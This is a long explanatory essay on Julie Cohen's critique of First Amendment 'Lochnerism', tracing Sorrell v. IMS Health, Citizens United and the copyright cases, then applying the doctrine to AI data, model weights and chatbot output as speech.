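# Julie Cohen's "The Zombie First Amendment" and free speech law as a limit on AI regulation

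## How a business regulation becomes a free speech case

Julie E. Cohen teaches privacy, surveillance and intellectual property law at Georgetown Law. In *The Zombie First Amendment* (2015), she argued that US free speech law increasingly protects the ownership and commercial processing of information, and so shields business from regulation. The article concerns data processing, copyright, campaign finance and media ownership. Applying its argument to AI is an inference, but an easy one, because AI companies also process information for profit and some have responded to new laws and lawsuits with free speech claims.

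### Coverage, protection and the levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press. A company that wants a court to strike down a regulation on this ground has to win two arguments. The first is about coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to the regulated activity at all. If it does, the second is about protection, which is whether the regulation survives the legal test that then applies.

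Much speech falls outside the First Amendment's coverage. Antitrust law, for example, punishes two executives who agree to fix a price without applying any free speech test, even though all they did was speak. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer made this point about antitrust, securities regulation and sexual harassment law. G.S. Hans recounts his argument in *No Exit* (2021), an essay on the ten years of privacy litigation after *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the case at the centre of this section. *First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability* similarly argues that most civil wrongs committed through words now lie outside First Amendment protection and should stay there.

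When an economic regulation raises no free speech issue, a court normally asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it, and the answer is nearly always yes. If the First Amendment covers the regulated activity, the government must justify the law, and how strong that justification must be depends on how the court classifies the law.

A law is content-based if it depends on the subject or message of the speech. Such laws usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which few laws pass. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a town's sign code because the code set different limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events. The Court did not require proof that the town disliked any of the messages. A law that favours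 one side of an argument is viewpoint-based, and courts presume it unconstitutional.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, such as a volume limit for concerts in a park. The law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed, and governments often win.

So much of the dispute is over how courts classify a law. Hans describes three possibilities for a privacy law. If a court thinks the law regulates conduct, the First Amendment probably has no role. If it thinks the law regulates commercial speech, it applies intermediate scrutiny, and if it sees a restriction based on content, it may apply strict scrutiny. The statute's text and the harm it was meant to prevent could be the same in all three cases.

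### Two tests for business speech

Commercial speech means speech such as advertising and product information, which states may regulate more freely than political speech. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York's utility regulator had banned advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It has four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the state may ban it.
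2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York passed the first three steps. Electricity is lawful, saving energy is a substantial interest, and less advertising plausibly means less consumption. The state failed the fourth step because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient devices that would not have raised total energy use. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court relaxed this step to require a reasonable fit between ends and means rather than the least restrictive rule.

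Compelled disclosure, a legal duty to publish information, also counts as a regulation of speech because it makes someone say what they would rather leave out. Courts sometimes apply a lighter test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser, it reasoned, has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require the disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

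Some lower courts have applied *Zauderer* to disclosure laws with purposes other than preventing deception, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice did not describe the clinics' own services, and the Court considered abortion a controversial topic. A business that objects to a disclosure requirement therefore has good reason to argue that the required statement is contested or is about something other than what it sells. AI companies could make the same argument against laws that require them to publish information.

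### Sorrell v. IMS Health

In *Sorrell* (2011), a rule about the sale of pharmacy records became a free speech case. Ashutosh Bhagwat's paper *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012) describes the trade in these records. American patients need a doctor's authorisation for prescription drugs, so drug makers aim their marketing at doctors and send sales representatives, known as detailers, to their offices. A detailer who knows what a doctor already prescribes can make a better pitch. Pharmacies have this information because the law requires them to record who wrote each prescription. Many sold it to data firms such as IMS Health, which analysed it and sold the results to the manufacturers. The profit was mainly in branded drugs still under patent, which have much higher margins than generics.

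Vermont passed a law against this in 2007. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the doctor or let others use those records to market drugs, and manufacturers could not use them for marketing. The state wanted to protect doctors' privacy and to lower medical costs by steering prescriptions towards generics. Data firms and manufacturers sued. A federal trial court upheld the law, but the Second Circuit appeals court struck it down. The First Circuit had upheld similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine. It had treated the data as a product and compared selling it to selling beef jerky.

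The Supreme Court sided with the companies by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion began with who could use the records and for what. Researchers could use them, and insurers could use them to urge doctors towards cheaper drugs, as Julin, Isani and Acosta point out in *The Dog That Did Bark* (2012). Manufacturers could not use the same records to urge doctors the other way. The restriction was content-based because it depended on the purpose of the communication, marketing, and speaker-based because it applied to a particular group. The statute also included the legislature's finding that drug marketing often worked against Vermont's goals, which for the majority made the law viewpoint-based as well.

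Vermont replied that it was regulating commerce and that any effect on speech was incidental. The majority agreed that commercial regulations may incidentally burden speech. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without violating free speech. But the majority held that Vermont's law burdened speech directly, because it was aimed at what detailers said to doctors.

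The opinion makes this sound more obvious than it was. Julin and colleagues, who were IMS Health's own lawyers in the litigation, concede that the Court could have seen it differently. Much of what a detailer tells a doctor is information about dosage, warnings and approved uses, which Vermont did not object to. Its real disagreement was with what doctors prescribed. They write that the Court had to look past this and treat the statute simply as a way of silencing people who were trying to persuade doctors.

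The majority then rejected Vermont's justifications. It reasoned that privacy could not justify the law, because the law let the same records circulate for many purposes other than marketing. Doctors who found detailers a nuisance could decline to see them. The state also wanted to reduce costs, but it was trying to change doctors' decisions by keeping truthful information from them, which the majority thought paternalistic.

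The opinion leaves unclear which test Vermont's law failed. It calls for "heightened" scrutiny and cites strict scrutiny cases, but then works through the *Central Hudson* factors and states that a stricter test would give the same result. Commentators have disagreed about how to read it ever since. Bhagwat reads the decision as a stringent application of *Central Hudson* that blurred intermediate scrutiny into strict. Hans reads Kennedy as finding the law subject to strict scrutiny, with the commercial speech test as a fallback that Vermont also failed. On either reading, the decision gave commercial speakers more protection than they had under the older cases.

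The Court did not decide whether selling data is itself speech, because the burden on marketing was enough reason to strike down the statute. But Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the Court's precedents, and that there was a strong argument for treating the prescribing records the same way. He also referred to a rule that information is speech, and declined to consider Vermont's request for an exception to it. These remarks are dicta, meaning that the result did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them. Most of the argument about *Sorrell* since 2011 has been about how much weight to give them.

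### Breyer's dissent and the warning about Lochner

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, saw the case as one of ordinary economic regulation. The records existed only because government required pharmacies to keep them, and the Court had never held that the First Amendment stops government from restricting the use of information gathered under such a mandate. He would have applied a lenient test, but he thought Vermont's law also passed the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

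His broader objection was that regulation is almost always content-based and speaker-based in the majority's sense. A rule for drug makers, for example, applies to drug makers and concerns what they do with drugs. If those features trigger heightened scrutiny, judges will end up reviewing much of what regulators do. At worst, he warned, the Court was bringing back *Lochner*.

*Lochner v. New York* (1905) struck down a state law that limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. The Court found a "liberty of contract" in the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee that no state may take away liberty without due process of law, and held that the limit interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to agree on hours. For about three decades, courts used this idea against a range of labour and business laws. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 1937, during the New Deal,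 and has since left most economic policy to legislatures. *Lochner* became shorthand for judges imposing their own economic views in the name of a constitutional right, and critics who think free speech claims are now used the same way call this First Amendment Lochnerism.

Kennedy answered by quoting Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in his *Lochner* dissent that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics*, a Victorian defence of laissez-faire. Kennedy added that the Constitution does enact the First Amendment. This is a good retort, since the text mentions freedom of speech but not liberty of contract. But it assumes that Vermont's law restricted speech in the relevant sense, which Breyer disputed. Amanda Shanor goes further in *The New Lochner* (2016), arguing that the deregulatory idea of free speech has no limiting principle and would make self-government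 impossible if courts followed it all the way.

Breyer's dissent is weaker on data. Bhagwat complains that Breyer barely engages with Kennedy's remarks about information and never explains why disclosing a fact should stop being speech because a regulator required someone to record it. Even if Breyer is right about government mandates, his argument covers pharmacy records but not the much larger quantity of personal data that companies collect on their own initiative.

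### A badly drafted statute, or data as speech?

On the narrow reading of *Sorrell*, Vermont lost because it wrote a bad law. The privacy scholar Neil Richards is the best-known defender of this reading, and Hans sets out his argument. Richards compares the case with *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), where the Court struck down a ban on certain racist and otherwise bigoted "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke violence. States may ban all fighting words, but St. Paul could not ban only some of them based on the views they expressed. If Vermont made the same mistake, its law would have failed even if prescribing records had no First Amendment protection, and the decision leaves open whether data is speech.

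The opinion supports this reading. Kennedy contrasted Vermont's law with HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, which he called a more coherent policy. He also wrote that Vermont might have had a stronger position if it had banned nearly all sales and disclosures of the records. The blog TeachPrivacy, which agrees with Richards, concludes that the law failed because it was too narrow.

The broad reading takes the dicta at face value. On the day of the decision, Berin Szoka, president of the advocacy group TechFreedom, said the Court had "unequivocally" declared information to be speech. That overstates the ruling, because the Court expressly left the question open. Julin and colleagues argue more carefully for a similar conclusion, that *Sorrell* requires strict scrutiny for every law that restricts the sale or disclosure of information. They imagine Vermont forbidding people to tell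 a newspaper which drugs their doctors prescribed, and then forbidding the newspaper's subscribers to use what they read in drug marketing. Any court would strike that down, they say, and they consider IMS Health a publisher that happened to use computers.

Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) makes the fullest scholarly case that data is, for practical purposes, speech in every context relevant to privacy debates. She argues that lawmakers worry about data because people can learn from it and form new opinions, so a law that interferes with the creation of knowledge should face First Amendment scrutiny. She thinks narrower privacy rules could survive that scrutiny. In 2000, before *Sorrell*, Eugene Volokh had "reluctantly" concluded that broad information privacy rules could not be reconciled with free speech doctrine.

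Bhagwat thinks the precedents favour treating disclosure as speech, since the Court had already treated credit reports and the alcohol content on beer labels that way, but he finds the consequences for privacy alarming, which puts him in neither camp. He proposes giving less protection to personal details that contribute little to democratic self-government. IMS Health's lawyers object that censorship of private matters is as bad as censorship of public ones.

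The narrow reading is the better account of what the Court decided, because it rests on the result alone, without the dicta that the broad reading needs. Kennedy's remark about a stronger position for a wider ban is weaker evidence for it than it looks, though. Laws with many exceptions tend to fail any serious test, because the exceptions suggest that the stated purpose was not the real one, so Vermont could have been better off with a wider ban even if the records were fully protected speech. The Supreme Court did not review another privacy law on free speech grounds in the following decade, as Hans notes, so lower courts had to choose between the readings.

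The narrow reading of *Sorrell* also protects regulations less than it first seems to. If the law in that case failed because it singled out one industry and one use of data, Breyer was right that many other laws do the same, and they could fail too. Cohen shares the privacy scholars' worry about the consequences of *Sorrell*, but she doubts that the case was an exception and sees it as part of a wider realignment of free speech law.

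## Cohen's argument that speech rights follow ownership

Cohen thought three Supreme Court decisions followed one pattern, in which courts found protected speech wherever someone already had a property right, or something like one, in the information. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) and *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Court let Congress expand copyright with almost no free speech review. In *Sorrell*, it applied demanding scrutiny to a rule about selling data. In the years before 2015, copyright scholars objected to the first two decisions as copyright exceptionalism, while privacy scholars thought *Sorrell* was the odd case. Cohen agreed with both groups about the likely consequences, but she thought the charge of exceptionalism was "probably wrong".

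Cohen calls the result zombie free speech jurisprudence, doctrine that keeps the form of free speech law but has lost its concern for expressive equality and serves economic power. In Part I of the article, she traces the pattern through Supreme Court decisions. In Part II, she looks for its causes in the ordinary law of informational capitalism, an economy in which profit depends on owning, collecting and processing information.

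### Citizens United and the owners of the media

Cohen starts with *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a political speech case. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for independent spending that supported or opposed candidates for federal office. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to use video on demand to distribute a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 5–4.

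Most of the public anger at *Citizens United* was about the idea that corporations have free speech rights. Many scholars had expected the Court to accept that idea, and Cohen points out that it had long treated the owners of media companies as holders of First Amendment rights. She focuses on how the majority used those companies in its reasoning. Congress had exempted them from the ban on corporate election spending to make the law easier to defend. The majority used the exemption as an argument against the ban, reasoning that media corporations spend their money on speech and other corporations have a right to do the same.

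Cohen thinks this confuses freedom of speech with freedom of the press. In her view, media companies have a special constitutional place because they run platforms on which many different people can speak, which the copyright scholar Neil Netanel called a structural function. A car manufacturer that buys a political advertisement runs no such platform and resembles a newspaper only in having money to spend on speech. Cohen concludes that, for the Court, expressive freedom ultimately depends on ownership, so that anyone with resources can speak and whoever owns the means of communication can speak most fully.

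Cohen traces the mistake to older broadcasting cases. In the mid-twentieth century, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations to make room for opposing views. It argued that without this requirement, owners could decide what everyone else got to say, so controlling a station was different from having a right to speak. The Court instead upheld the rules because broadcast frequencies were scarce, and treated the stations as speakers whose rights were limited by that scarcity. That justification no longer holds when cable and the internet add channels, even if a few companies control them.

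The broadcasting cases were less favourable to owners than this makes them sound. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court wrote that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters, though five years later it refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers. The stated rule in *Citizens United* also covered more than owners. The majority held that government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, which freed unions and small nonprofits as well as large companies to spend on such speech. Cohen's reading is more convincing as an account of the decision's effects, since a right to unlimited spending benefits the wealthiest speakers most.

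The Court could have avoided the constitutional question, because election law was arguably not meant to regulate a full-length film that viewers had to order. The majority declined to draw that line because it thought letting courts decide which speech to favour was dangerous. Cohen considers this refusal to separate electioneering from other expression the other notable feature of the case.

### When information is property, and when it is contraband

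Part I makes three further claims: that speech is property, that proprietary information processing is speech, and that proprietary information can be contraband.

Cohen relies on *Sorrell* for her claim about information processing. Her heading makes the claim sound like settled law, but the Court left open whether selling data is itself speech. The claim works better as a prediction about where the doctrine was heading, and she does write that free speech law "is becoming" a zombie jurisprudence.

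Copyright is the plainest example of speech as property, since it lets one person stop others from repeating certain words, images or music. *Eldred* concerned a 1998 statute that added twenty years to both existing and new copyrights. Eric Eldred, who published old books online for free, argued that the statute violated the First Amendment. The Court answered that copyright already protects free speech because it covers only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and permits fair use, such as quotation in a review. It concluded that courts did not need to apply further First Amendment scrutiny as long as Congress left these traditional features alone.

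The Supreme Court went further in *Golan*. In 1994, Congress had restored copyright in many foreign works that were in the American public domain, where anyone could use them without permission. The conductor Lawrence Golan and others who had relied on such works sued. In 2007, a federal appeals court held that the law required First Amendment scrutiny because it had changed the traditional features of copyright. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the law without heightened scrutiny. Before that ruling, Lange, Weaver and Reed had complained in their article *Golan v. Holder* that copyright was almost completely immune from the First Amendment. They blamed the Court for never properly examining the theory that copyright itself protects speech, which the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer had put forward forty years earlier.

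The Court demanded a strong justification in *Sorrell*, where Vermont had stopped drug companies from using certain facts to persuade doctors, but very little when Congress stopped orchestras from freely performing music that had been free for years. Both laws restricted communication, but Vermont's limited what the holders of valuable information could do with it, while the copyright statutes gave the holders more control. Michael Madison, a law professor who reviewed a draft of Cohen's article for Jotwell in January 2015, says the result is that courts presume a regulation of speech is invalid unless it defines or advances a property claim or something similar.

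The word "contraband" refers to the other side of this rule, which is that the law can treat the unauthorised movement of information that belongs to someone much like smuggling. Cohen cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal statute that made it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups the government had designated as terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the statute as applied to them, reasoning that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate.

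Cohen argues from *Humanitarian Law Project*, *Eldred* and *Golan* that courts accept some distinctions between speakers and kinds of content as principled, although such distinctions counted against Vermont in *Sorrell*. In the draft that Madison quotes, she writes that the decisions together establish "a generally deregulatory stance toward proprietary, profit-motivated uses of information" and provide a basis for "circuit breakers" that stop other uses when those uses threaten proprietary interests.

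*Humanitarian Law Project* fits Cohen's argument least well, because no company's property was at stake and the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on national security. The copyright cases also have another explanation, since the Constitution expressly allows Congress to grant copyrights and *Eldred* relied on that history. Someone who prefers the exceptionalist view can therefore explain each decision separately. Cohen's argument has the advantage of explaining *Sorrell* and *Golan* together, whereas the separate explanations treat the pattern across them as a coincidence.

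Cohen's boldest claim, that speech advancing economic interests now receives the strongest protection of all, overstates the doctrine. Commercial speech still officially receives less protection than political speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), decided a few months before *Sorrell*, the Court protected members of a small church who had picketed a soldier's funeral with hateful signs, even though they owned no valuable information and were not selling anything.

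### Symptoms of changes in ordinary law

Cohen argues in Part II that free speech decisions are symptoms of unequal power over information, not its cause. She looks for the causes in areas of law that shape private economic power more directly, which she groups under four headings.

"Corporate citizens in the marketplace" and "industrial copyright" concern how trademark and copyright law treat the expressive speech of companies. These rules determine who needs whose permission to use much of popular culture, even before anyone raises a free speech claim. For example, the owner of a famous trademark can object to some uses of it that confuse nobody, and a company normally owns the copyright in what its employees create at work.

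Cohen uses the term "biopolitical public domain" for personal data that companies may take freely. "Biopolitical" comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the management of whole populations. Cohen (2018) develops the idea in *The biopolitical public domain*, arguing that the data economy depends on two assumptions. The first is that personal information is a pool of material that anyone may take as an input to production. The second is that this information is raw, so the knowledge and the claim to legal privilege come from the company that processes it. Cohen observes that this way of thinking is foreign to privacy law but common in intellectual property law, where the public domain has long meant material that anyone may use freely.

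The prescribing records in *Sorrell* fit this description. The Court heard a free speech claim from the company that had processed them, but nobody in the case could assert an equally strong right for the people the records described.

Applying Cohen's argument that speech rights follow ownership to AI training is an inference, and it gives no clear answer when an AI company and a publisher are on opposite sides. Developers have used text from the public web as raw material, much as data brokers use personal information, but copyright owners have claims to a lot of that text.

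"Circuit breakers in the net" covers ways to stop information that is circulating without permission. According to Madison, state secrets are a main subject of this part of the article. The takedown system in US copyright law is a commercial mechanism that fits the description. Under that system, a website that wants protection from liability removes material when a copyright owner complains, and no judge has to rule first.

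Cohen concludes that free speech law has failed to acknowledge any of these changes, a failure she calls intellectual and moral. Even so, she thinks the First Amendment cannot be the main tool for rebalancing freedom of expression. This follows from her diagnosis, because even if the Supreme Court overruled *Sorrell*, data firms would still hold the records and the law would still let them collect more.

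But Cohen separates cause from symptom too sharply. Vermont tried to change the ordinary law on who could use prescribing records, and the Supreme Court struck the change down under the First Amendment. Decisions like that help to preserve the inequalities that produced them. A state that follows Cohen's advice and rewrites its data or property law can expect to have to defend the new statute under the doctrine she criticises.

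### Critics who would repair the doctrine

Kessler and Pozen (2018), in *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment*, agree with much of Cohen's historical account but have more hope for free speech law. They connect First Amendment Lochnerism to informational capitalism, but also to the collapse of an early twentieth-century view of civil liberties that was friendlier to the state and to organised labour. They find little help in the standard theories of free speech because truth, autonomy and democracy are so abstract that each can support either side of a dispute such as campaign finance.

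Kessler and Pozen put more faith in three kinds of practical argument. Judges can apply the First Amendment to fewer activities or less strictly, look for speech interests on both sides of a case, or ask how a rule affects the whole system of expression instead of one speaker. In *Sorrell*, for example, a judge might have treated the data sales as ordinary commerce, considered whether patients speak less openly when data about their prescriptions can be sold, or asked whether doctors were hearing mostly from the makers of expensive drugs. Kessler and Pozen concede that these arguments may eventually prove inadequate, and that critics would then need a new language.

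The cases they collect also show that First Amendment Lochnerism is broader than Cohen describes. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court held that public employees who do not join a union cannot be made to pay it fees for collective bargaining. Justice Kagan accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment" against economic policy. The state employee who won the case had objected to a deduction from his pay and owned no means of communication.

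*The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) proposes that courts distinguish more firmly between corporations and human beings. In cases about corporate commercial speech, judges would use consumer welfare to represent the public interest, as they already do in antitrust. The constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis favours proportionality, an approach common in courts outside the United States. A judge asks whether a law pursues a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means, then weighs its benefits against the burden on speech. Showing that a law is content-based would be far from enough to decide the case.

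Any of these reforms could have saved Vermont's statute, so they offer states more in the short run than Cohen's article does. But they would do less about the distribution of information, which she thinks matters most. A rule about corporations would also leave out some of the owners she is concerned with, because a single rich person can own a network.

### The missing way forward

Madison admired the article but noted that Cohen makes no real effort to propose a way forward, and does not claim to. He considers her identification of problems with access to resources and their allocation an important start. Extending her zombie metaphor, he argues that redistributing resources would starve the zombie, but that the only sure way to kill it is to destroy its brain, by which he means the habit of treating speech as a thing.

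In a 1935 essay, the legal scholar Felix Cohen argued that courts protected trade names because they were valuable, when much of their value came from the courts' protection. This circular reasoning made a policy choice look like the discovery of existing property. If judges reason about data in the same way, changing who owns it would not correct the mistake.

In *Tailoring Election Regulation*, Cohen (2020) argued that a law against election manipulation on online platforms could survive even strict scrutiny if legislators and judges described the problem better. Most lawyers assumed that courts would quickly strike down any such law that went beyond disclosure rules for advertising. They expected courts to hold that the First Amendment covers the data processing involved, and then to apply strict scrutiny. Cohen set aside the question of whether the First Amendment covers that processing.

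Courts judge whether a law is narrowly tailored by comparing it with the harm it addresses, so the result depends on how they understand that harm. Cohen identifies three conventional models: a bottleneck in distribution, a rational listener, and an intermediary who intentionally helps a wrongdoer. She thinks none of them fits online platforms, which have different incentives and fail in different ways. She proposes that courts look at the platform itself, which she defines as an intermediary that uses data-driven algorithms and standardised technical connections to facilitate dealings among its users. If the harm comes from how that system targets and spreads messages, a law about its design may be narrowly tailored even though it prohibits no particular message.

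In *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech*, Cohen (2022) responded to a book on election disinformation by the legal scholar Richard Hasen. She agreed with him that limits on audience targeting, borrowed from privacy regulation, should supplement ordinary election law. In *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, Cohen (2023) considered online speech in general. She criticised free speech scholars for concentrating on who owns platforms and which posts they remove, and for paying too little attention to how the user's feed, the software supplied to app developers and the advertiser's dashboard together determine what spreads. So although she had argued in 2015 that courts reward ownership, she did not think regulators should look only at owners.

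This answers part of Madison's objection by giving legislators something to try, and election laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within a hundred feet of polling places. But the 2020 essay concerns only one subject and does not challenge the treatment of information as property. It also depends on judges accepting a new account of the harm, although Cohen had earlier described their doctrine as mindlessly following existing entitlements. *Sorrell* is also an awkward precedent for limits on targeting, because the Vermont law struck down in that case was such a limit. A state would have to show that protecting elections is a much stronger reason than lowering drug costs, and that its law has fewer convenient exceptions than Vermont's.

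### Tech oligarchy and artificial general intelligence

Cohen is less hopeful about regulation in her more recent *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). She defines oligarchy as extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She argues that a small group of very rich men dominate the largest technology companies to an unusual degree. Their power comes partly from how they have arranged corporate governance and partly from their companies' infrastructure, which people around the world cannot avoid. She writes that this power is by design "largely impervious" to the traditional tools of economic regulation.

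Cohen thinks tech oligarchs depend on a strong and wealthy state to enrich themselves, so she does not think they want a weak one, whatever they say about deregulation. Ordinary businesses try to capture the agencies that regulate them, but Cohen argues that tech oligarchs are trying to rebuild public institutions in forms they can control. She cites decentralised finance and the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in 2025.

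If she is right, winning the First Amendment argument would achieve less than the 2020 essay implies, because a law could survive strict scrutiny and still leave intact the power of the people behind the company.

Cohen also expects generative AI to reinforce the advantages of the most dominant states and technology firms, because it needs large datasets and concentrated computing power. She describes the quest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as an oligarchic project like space colonisation. Such projects promise the oligarchs personal advantage, but she thinks they also have a more radical aim. They want to hollow out existing institutions and rebuild them around privately controlled, data-driven systems, so that they alone define the human future.

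Cohen describes her account of this power as speculative. The part about AGI is especially hard to test because it depends on the motives of a few billionaires, whereas readers can check her interpretation of *Sorrell* against the opinion. Many of the researchers and investors who work towards AGI also have other reasons for doing so.

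## The case that data, code and AI outputs are speech

Cohen sees free speech law as protecting owners, but many legal scholars and civil liberties groups think it protects anyone who wants to learn or share information, whatever technology they use. They first made this argument about data and software, and have since extended it to what chatbots write.

### Data and the making of knowledge

In *Is Data Speech?*, Bambauer also proposes that when it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers an activity, courts should ask why the government wants to regulate it. Her argument rests on a limited right, which the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013) recorded in her workshop notes, *Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4*, as "a negative right to create knowledge". It stops the government from deliberately keeping people ignorant but does not entitle anyone to information.

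Courts already accept part of this argument. A brief by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) supporting the chatbot company Character Technologies cites several such rulings. In one, a 2018 case about undercover filming on Idaho farms, the Ninth Circuit appeals court reasoned that it would make no sense to protect a book but not the writing of it. Bambauer's test also explains why price-fixing law raises no free speech problem. The law targets the collusion, not anything the executives might learn from each other.

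Neil Richards's *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment* (2005) had answered an earlier version of the argument. Like Schauer, Richards thought many commercial rules about speech fall outside the First Amendment, so a rule does not become a speech restriction just because it concerns information. Bambauer's motive test is meant to separate speech restrictions from other rules about information. But confidentiality rules usually aim to stop someone from finding something out, so the test would treat most privacy law as restricting speech, contrary to Richards's view.

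Applying her test to AI training goes beyond her article. A rule that kept certain political writings out of training data would clearly fail the test, but a copyright rule would probably never trigger it, because its purpose is to get authors paid.

### Source code and model weights

As a mathematics student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and a paper describing the method. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in the late 1990s, reasoning that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange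 ideas about programming.

The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did when run and affected speech only incidentally.

These cases matter for AI because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model on their own computers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that rules on these open models might have to satisfy the First Amendment.

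The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He notes that *Bernstein* has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and the dispute ended before the court ruled again. He also argues that the decision's own reasoning covered code that people read. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by looking at them, and their main use is to instruct a machine. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that this does not make padlocks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude in *Securing the Weights* that releasing weights is conduct.

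Rozenshtein's point about function is more convincing than his point about readability. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read without a computer, and a ban on publishing it would plainly restrict speech. He accepts a similar point about video games, and concedes that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He thinks this will rarely matter, because most people use models that run on a company's servers.

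If courts follow Rozenshtein, a ban on publishing dangerous weights would usually need only a rational basis. If they treat weights as speech, *Corley* suggests that the ban could still survive if it targets what the model can do, such as attack computer networks, and not the ideas in its answers. A licensing scheme would be harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway.

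*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off. Later that month, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had represented Bernstein, responded that code is still speech. But Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, whereas this order cut people off from a service, so the interest of its users is a better basis for a free speech objection than the code cases are.

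### *Moody v. NetChoice* and editorial control

A chatbot's answers, unlike model weights, are in ordinary language, so the harder question is whose speech they are. One view is that they are the speech of the developer, who has a right of editorial control like a newspaper's. The leading modern case on that right is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The trade association NetChoice argued that the laws were unconstitutional on their face, meaning in all or most of their applications. One federal appeals court had sided with the platforms and another with Texas. The Supreme Court vacated both judgments because neither court had examined the full range of activities the laws affected. All nine justices agreed on that result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*.

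Justice Kagan then went further, writing for herself and four other justices that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. The opinion left open how the First Amendment applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and follows no such standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC, adds that states may still regulate curation for other reasons, such as promoting competition.

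Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but had doubts about applying it to AI. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, she wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice because the algorithm carries it out. But she wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what counts. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida relied on this passage when she declined, at an early stage of the case against Character Technologies, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

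In *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues that the judge looked for human choice in the wrong place. Developers choose the text that a model learns from, the alignment objectives that training rewards, and the guardrails that make it refuse some requests. Each choice affects the views that the model tends to express. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and people blamed Google, which soon changed the system. Barthold thinks blaming Google would make no sense if the outputs expressed nothing of Google's.

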